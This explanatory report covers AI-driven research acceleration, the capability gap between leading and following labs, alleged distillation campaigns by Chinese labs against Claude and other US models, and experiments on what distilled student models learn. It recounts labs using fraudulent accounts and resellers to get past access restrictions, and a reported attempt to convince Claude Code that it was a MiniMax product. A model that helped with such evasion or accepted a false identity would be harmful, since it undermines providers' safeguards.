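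Choosing the next step in research is harder to automate than carrying it out. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A judge model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

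OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This measures how long agents run, which may be a poor guide to how much they achieve. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

METR tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is in the table with the others.

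| Source | Measure | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic | Researchers' own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| Kwa (2026), of METR | Researchers' effective output, inferred from the amount of code | More than 2 times |
| METR | Growth of Anthropic's scores on its version of the ECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
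| METR | The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figures are smaller when the measure is closer to what models can do. Anthropic accepts that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

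The acceleration is clearer when the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), Anthropic may instead have had the same one-off speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

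Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its case for a large AI contribution since then rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't determine whether that contribution was large.

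JS Denain of Epoch AI took a middle position in a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). He thought the labs' published data showed that researchers were getting a lot of value from AI, but was not strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is stronger evidence than he had then.

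### Whether faster research widens the gap

AI can speed up research for both leaders and followers, but leaders could gain more because they have better models and can run more copies of them. Epoch AI argued in April that this could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power between them stayed fixed, though it considered the speedup at that point noticeable at most.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side would gain 10 ECI points a year without AI's help, and that over the past year the best models went steadily from adding nothing to doubling that rate. A leader using its newest private model gains 20 points a year. A follower with equally good researchers but tools 105 days older gains about 17, so the gap widens by about 3 points a year. If the tools are eight months older, the follower gains about 13 and the gap widens by almost 7. This calculation doesn't depend on the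 ratio of the two sides' computing power.

Faster progress by the leader also widens the gap in points, even if the follower's delay stays the same. A copier with a 240-day delay is 9 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, and 18 points behind one that gains 28.

The trends only partly support this. In July, scaling01 estimated that OpenAI was gaining 14.3 points a year, about the same as Moonshot (13.8) and less than Z.ai (16.2). Only Anthropic was clearly faster, at 18.1 points without Mythos Preview and 25 with it. If AI help were already a large advantage for every leading lab, OpenAI should also have been gaining faster than Moonshot and Z.ai. These trends don't include the strong US releases of the autumn.

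Computing power could also limit the effect. Researchers who come up with ideas and write code faster still need chips to run their experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. If most experiments are waiting for chips, better AI assistants help less, and the gap depends mainly on who has more chips.

祁 expects the gap to widen because US labs are making it harder for rivals to learn from their models while using those models more in their own research, and these trends reinforce each other. 祁 concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in the speed of development. That seems right. Faster research should widen the gap, but so far the effect is probably a few points a year, which is hard to separate from the usual swings after each release.

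### What limits the advantage

Followers also hold models back, as DeepSeek did when it used an unreleased R1-series model to help train V3. The published gap understates the real one only if US labs hold models back longer than followers do. They probably do, since scaling01 thinks US labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap.

Holding a model back also does little to prevent copying if a competitor sells something comparable. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April, has an ECI close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may have been better at particular skills, such as hacking, but followers had a teacher of similar general capability 47 days before Fable 5 came out. That would cut the 240-day delay above to 193 days.

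Owners can't always make full use of a private model either. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs used 59 percent less computing power for Astra-class models. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to weaker models.

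Labs also face commercial pressure to release their models. Sales help pay for the next training run, and an unreleased model loses its market value quickly. At the recent rate of one new ECI record every 44 days, a lab that waited 105 days to release a model would typically see two new records before launch.

### The debate over keeping models internal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was examining the company's acceleration at the time. Keeping a model internal makes it harder for outsiders to misuse or copy, but doesn't by itself slow development, because the lab can still use the model to build the next one.

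Secrecy also leaves the public with less information. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster.

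The details that would help the public judge the risk might therefore also help rivals catch up. Mowshowitz accepts some redactions as necessary to get METR's assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. OpenAI wants the law to require all leading companies, itself included, to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. These reports could show how far ahead the private models are without giving rivals any outputs to train on.

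Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same, but argues that a pause by one lab alone would mainly change who is in front. Unreleased models make an agreement to slow down or pause difficult to check because, as Anthropic notes, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

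## How labs train on the outputs of a rival's model

A lab that distils a rival's model through its interface follows much the same steps as it would with a model of its own. But the rival decides how much of the output to reveal, and its terms of service usually forbid using that output to build a competitor. Closed-model developers have long had such terms, though Interconnects wrote in February 2026 that nobody had taken action against the smaller developers who broke them.

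### From prompts to a training run

The lab first picks a skill and writes prompts that call for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate example that has Claude act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks like ordinary use, but Anthropic says it received variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

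The interface returns text for a simple question, and for an agent task it also returns tool calls, which are structured requests such as "open this file" or "run these tests". The customer's software carries out each request and sends back the result, and the model chooses its next step. The customer therefore has a record of the task, every action, every result and the final answer. If the model fixes a bug in 20 steps, that record is one long worked example. A lab that fine-tunes a student model on it normally trains the student to predict only the teacher model's words and tool calls, because the results come from the software environment.

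A lab that trains on a rival model's outputs usually doesn't get the model's private reasoning. Leading providers hide the reasoning trace or return only a summary. Fear of distillation is probably why Google started hiding Gemini's traces, according to Interconnects. For a hard maths problem, the student model is trained on a clean solution without the failed attempts that came before it.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to fill this gap by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An explanation written afterwards can be useful training data, but it may differ from the steps that led to the answer.

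Next, the lab filters what it has collected, with the same kinds of checks as in an internal pipeline. A Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes two published Chinese examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

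Preparing the data can take far more tokens than end up in the training set. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this kind, in which a model processes a lot of existing data to produce a little good data.

The results can enter training at several points:

| What the rival's model supplies | Where the lab uses it | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Translated or cleaned-up text | Preparing the data | GPT-4o mini in the Shanghai project |
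| Answers and agent sessions to imitate | SFT | OpenAI's o1 in the same project |
| New tasks | Reinforcement learning | One of the two main aims of the campaigns Anthropic describes |
| Grades | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's use of Claude to score answers against rubrics |

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on a rival's outputs appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The lab pays for an answer once and can reuse it in every later training run. Tasks can be reused in the same way, but grades much less so, because each grade applies to one attempt by the student model and the lab has to buy new ones as the student changes.

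### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and says the labs got access through resellers and false accounts.

A larger accusation followed on 10 June, in a letter to the two senior members of the US Senate's banking committee. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its AI research division of using roughly 25,000 fake accounts to hold about 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". Claude Fable 5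 was not released until 9 June, so the exchanges must have been with older models.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Skills that Anthropic says the lab targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
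| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in the February attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff. If those matches are right, there is little doubt about who was using the accounts, but it is less certain why they were using them.

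The MiniMax case offers better evidence of purpose. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly, so this alone proves little. Together, the repetitive prompts, narrow targets and matching dates are harder to explain as normal use.

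Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic counted seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic also disclosed that one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

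### Accusations by OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, when R1 was released, of extracting reasoning traces that OpenAI's interface hides by default. In February 2026 it told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round OpenAI's access restrictions and had systematically collected model outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Just Security adds that Google's Threat Intelligence Group documented similar attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini. Because three competing US companies have reported the same kind of activity, it is unlikely that Anthropic misread its own traffic.

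The US government has gone further than the companies by naming the Chinese models it thinks benefited. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that accused six companies. The next table combines the accounts in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

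| Company | US models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, since late 2024 | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT and Gemini models, since mid-2025 | Training Kimi K2 (with GPT-4o) and Kimi K3 (with Claude Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Improving Qwen at customer service and agent work |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, and Gemini | Training M2 |
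| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Improving Step 4 at coding and agent work |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product, probably because a student model trained on the sessions might otherwise learn to call itself Claude.

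The listed teachers for DeepSeek include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out after R1, so they can't have helped to train the original V3 or R1. They could have contributed to later versions. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have been used to train the originals.

The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July, days after Moonshot announced the model, the White House had already accused the company of copying Fable. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, probably too soon for K3 to have learned much from it. Anthropic's disclosure about a Fable- or Mythos-class case makes it plausible that Moonshot collected some data, but it doesn't show how much of that data reached K3.

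The advisory also says that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that there is no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't provide an independent estimate of that cost.

### Replies from China

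The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of AI chips.

China's Ministry of Commerce, responding on the industry's behalf, said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, it called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique and accused the US of double standards. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

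Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. Reuters reports that US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the regulators defended it as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that the technique is common and that US companies train on Chinese models' outputs. NVIDIA does so openly. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds two early academic examples, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, both trained on the outputs of GPT models. It also mentions Cursor's Composer 2, but Cursor built that model by further training the published weights of Kimi K2.5, so it didn't need to collect outputs.

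The strongest version of the Chinese argument is about fairness. According to the ministry, China's open models are available to companies everywhere, including in the US, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude to Chinese companies. This doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the public reacted sceptically, partly because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's moral position, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

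### How much text the exchanges contain

The number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much data a lab collected, because an exchange can be one line or a long report. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set has 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects says a set ten times that size would be very reasonable.

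The table applies the same assumption to all four labs and adds a lower one of 1,000 tokens per exchange.

| Lab | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Multiple of Olmo 3's SFT set, at 10,000 to 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 billion | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 billion | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 billion | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |
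| Alibaba | 28.8 billion | 288 to 720 billion | 14 to 36 |

The lower assumption matters because an agent works in steps, and the customer's software normally sends the whole history again at each one. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the average exchange contains about 25,000 tokens. But the session produces only 50,000 tokens of distinct text, or 1,000 per exchange. If Anthropic counts each step as an exchange, the amount of usable text could be a tenth or less of what Interconnects estimates.

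The US advisory mentions "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Taken literally, this also suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange or request, but the wording is too loose to be sure.

Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total is larger than Olmo 3's whole SFT set. At 25,000, it is more than twice the 330 billion tokens that the K2-Horizon flagship used for SFT. Amounts this large could matter in post-training if most of the text was good enough to keep.

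DeepSeek made 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of the total in the February accusation. Even the high estimate of 3.75 billion tokens is less than a fifth of Olmo 3's dataset. Grading with Claude would also have used up the exchanges quickly. If a student model makes 64 attempts at each task and each attempt needs one grade, 150,000 exchanges would cover about 2,300 tasks, whereas Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on 320,000 tasks.

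Interconnects concludes that this use of Claude would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. It suggests that a small team was experimenting without the knowledge of most of the people who trained DeepSeek's models, and that the access was too scattered to support a live reinforcement learning run. That seems right for the exchanges Anthropic counted. But the Shanghai project used only 10,750 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could still help with a narrow skill. And if the US agencies are right, Claude was only one of four model families that DeepSeek used as teachers.

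### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In an investigation published in November 2026, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation from US models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The records describe researchers using US models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems; companies building software to automate the process; and specialist workers preparing the material for training.

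Some of the teacher models were old. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. OpenAI had much stronger models by then, so an old teacher can evidently be good enough for a specific job.

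Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing, with guidance that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. The aim is to make AI cheap enough for factories to use widely. The documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a factory could just as well use a small model distilled from Qwen or DeepSeek.

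OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* summarises an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents with military connections. The review found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems.

Documents like these are good evidence that a practice exists, because the researchers describe their own methods and have no obvious reason to claim falsely that they used an American model as a teacher. They are poor evidence of how common the practice is. According to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), the review was not a survey and doesn't establish what proportion of companies use US outputs. The Alibaba paper, according to the same article, describes industrial uses of distillation but doesn't show that all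 of them used US outputs.

Relying on publications also skews the sample, because academics have to explain where their data came from, while a company that breaks a provider's terms has good reason to say nothing. The review is therefore probably better evidence about universities and specialised industrial models than about the training of Kimi or DeepSeek's flagship models.

### Missing and ambiguous evidence

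Anthropic's figures cover only the activity it detected on Claude. SCSP adds up the February and June accusations to at least 44.8 million exchanges. The individual figures sum to 45.35 million, and SCSP's total is lower because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. The true number could be much higher. Interconnects says it is hard to know how much untracked use there was of Claude or other American models.

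The count could also be too high, because it may include exchanges that had nothing to do with training. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers, developers and hobbyists among the resellers' customers, and SCSP cautions that using a reseller doesn't prove distillation.

Even if every account belonged to an AI lab, the lab's engineers may have used Claude to write ordinary software. Anthropic didn't say whether the February exchanges went through the API, the chat app or Claude Code, which would have helped to distinguish ordinary coding from distillation. The Alibaba-linked accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, and a programmer with an AI assistant could easily exceed that. Anthropic instead bases its case on the content of the prompts, but it hasn't published how many exchanges fit the suspicious pattern.

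The hardest thing to establish is what the rival did with the data, because a provider can see the answers it sends out but not the rival's training runs. Labs collect data for many experiments that never reach a released model, and they may drop a dataset that makes the student worse. Anthropic came closest to tracing the whole process in MiniMax's case, from data collection to model launch, but matching dates can't show how much Claude text was in the final training mix. The Shanghai paper names the teacher, the number of examples and the student, but no similar record is public for any of the flagship models in the accusations.

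## What a student model learns from a teacher's outputs and what it does not

A student model can learn a lot about solving maths and coding problems from a teacher's text. It picks up much less factual knowledge that way, and imitation alone prepares it poorly for long agent tasks. The best evidence comes from experiments on open-weight models in which the researchers chose the training data.

### Imitation before reasoning traces

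In early 2023, small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues tested this impression in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

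However, the students barely improved on tests of factual knowledge and coding, except where the training data closely matched the test. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the crowd workers often missed the factual errors in their answers. Starting from a larger base model (the pre-trained model before any fine-tuning) helped much more than adding imitation data.

Reasoning traces changed what a student could learn because they include steps that a finished answer leaves out, such as splitting up the problem, testing an idea, finding a mistake and trying something else. Each step is small enough for a weaker model to learn to predict.

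Traces probably don't explain all of the improvement, though. DeepSeek's dataset two years later was nearly 30 times as large as the biggest one in the 2023 study, and the base models were stronger.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher

The most informative experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 on reasoning and 200,000 on general tasks such as writing and translation. For the reasoning examples, an intermediate version of R1 answered each question several times, and the team kept only correct, readable answers. The full set has about 4.3 billion tokens, 92 percent of them maths and code.

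The team then fine-tuned six open-weight models on these examples, without reinforcement learning. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. In a separate run, the team trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test competition maths, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

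| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
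| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The students learned competition maths well. Even the smallest solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a far more capable general model at the time. They did less well on GPQA, where the 7-billion-parameter student only matched GPT-4o and scored 16 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest student scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

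This is likely because competition maths depends mostly on method, while GPQA also requires a lot of knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. A small model has less room to store facts, and only about 1 percent of the training tokens were about science. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for maths, which makes the contrast look larger.

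Epoch AI found the same unevenness when it estimated how much pre-training compute distillation saved. An ordinary model would need several times the students' pre-training compute to match their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. The estimated benefit of distillation therefore depends heavily on the choice of test.

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 26 points higher on AIME and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench than its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. A small model rarely finds a good strategy by trial and error, but the teacher's examples contain strategies that a much larger model has already found.

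Reinforcement learning may still work at that size. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters, later scored 79.5 percent on AIME 2024 after more extensive reinforcement learning. But Alibaba started from a fine-tuned model and didn't disclose the data behind it, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Distillation and reinforcement learning can also be combined, and Guo and colleagues expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve their distilled models.

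### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

OpenThoughts, an open project on training data for reasoning models, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find which data works best. Guha, Marten and colleagues report in *OpenThoughts* (2025) that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the target tests. They used QwQ to write 1.2 million examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. That model scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

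In the same study, filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain. That fits the K2 team's decision to leave most of its synthetic maths unchecked, and it suggests that student models learn mainly from the steps in a trace and less from whether the final answer is right.

Other groups have had similar trouble with strong teachers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a larger Qwen model was also a worse teacher than a specialist of the student's own size. The K2 team had the opposite experience when it switched to newer, stronger teachers, so weaker teachers are not always better.

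According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the training recipe behind this result, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, offer a mathematical account of when a stronger teacher makes a worse student. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Their formula for the student's loss $L_S$ is:

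$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's size, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens. The remaining symbols are positive constants the researchers fitted to their results.

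The first term is how good the teacher is, and the rest is how far the student falls short of it. For a teacher much stronger than the student, the middle factor is close to 1. Writing $K$ for the last factor, the formula becomes:

$$L_S \approx L_T + \frac{K}{L_T^{c_0}}$$

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. The student does best at:

$$L_T^{*} = (c_0 K)^{1/(c_0+1)}$$

Below that point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. $K$ falls as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a stronger student can benefit from a stronger teacher. The next table uses invented values, with $c_0 = 3$, $K = 9$ for the small student and $K = 5$ for the large one.

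| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Large student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (weakest teacher) | 3.11 | 2.88 |
| 2.3 | 3.04 | 2.71 |
| 2.0 (strongest teacher) | 3.13 | 2.63 |

A small student learns best from a mid-sized teacher, while a large student keeps improving as the teacher gets larger. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well each model can learn, and that the teacher's size affects the student only by changing the teacher's loss.

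They also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only below a certain data or compute budget, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always catches up. A lab that would have to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student directly.

A follower with access to a rival's model is in a favourable position because somebody else has paid to train the teacher. But these experiments pre-trained the student on the teacher's full output probabilities, which no commercial interface provides. The capacity gap may explain why QwQ was a better teacher than R1, but a difference in their writing styles would explain it equally well.

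### Why reinforcement learning limits copying

Distilled data gives a student a starting point, but much of a current model's ability comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which a rival's text can't replace. A student that only imitates also suffers from exposure bias, because it trains on the teacher's text but has to continue its own text when used. On-policy distillation, which trains the student on text it wrote itself, would help, but it requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes.

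The damage from exposure bias grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake gets every later step wrong. It will get about 0.5 steps wrong on average in a 10-step task and about 11 in a 50-step task, roughly 20 times as many for a task five times as long. If it always recovered immediately, it would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.5 in the longer one.

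R1's results suggest that a model may gain little in areas where its developer does less reinforcement learning. R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2 percent for V3, but on SWE-bench Verified it scored only 49.2 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for V3. Guo and colleagues explain that they had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much on software tasks because those tasks take so long to check.

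A transcript also can't replace a sandbox for the student to practise in. It shows the test output for the teacher's code edit, but if the student makes a different edit, the lab has to run the tests again.

### R1-Zero and reasoning without a teacher's examples

DeepSeek also showed that a model can learn to reason without examples from a teacher. It trained R1-Zero from the DeepSeek-V3 base model using only reinforcement learning. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right format. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

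During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how to check its work. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

Examples mattered more for making the model usable. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the team built R1 with several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows how three of the scores changed during that process.

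| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 12.2 |
| Base model after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 25.6 |
| After fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 |
| Final R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

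The final model scores only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but is far better at following instructions and editing code. Training on the small first set of examples left the model 19 points below R1-Zero in maths, and reinforcement learning then closed most of that gap.

R1-Zero is an imperfect example of a model learning to reason without a teacher, because its base model had already been trained on some worked reasoning by other models. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data on purpose when it pre-trained the base model, but the web pages it used contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. US agencies also allege that DeepSeek used American models to train V3, which contradicts DeepSeek's account of the base model.

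The method also needs a capable base model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47 percent on AIME after much the same training. R1-Zero shows that a lab with a strong base model and enough compute can do without a teacher in areas where a program can check the answers. It doesn't show that this is the cheapest route, or that it works for writing or legal advice.

### The dispute of summer 2026

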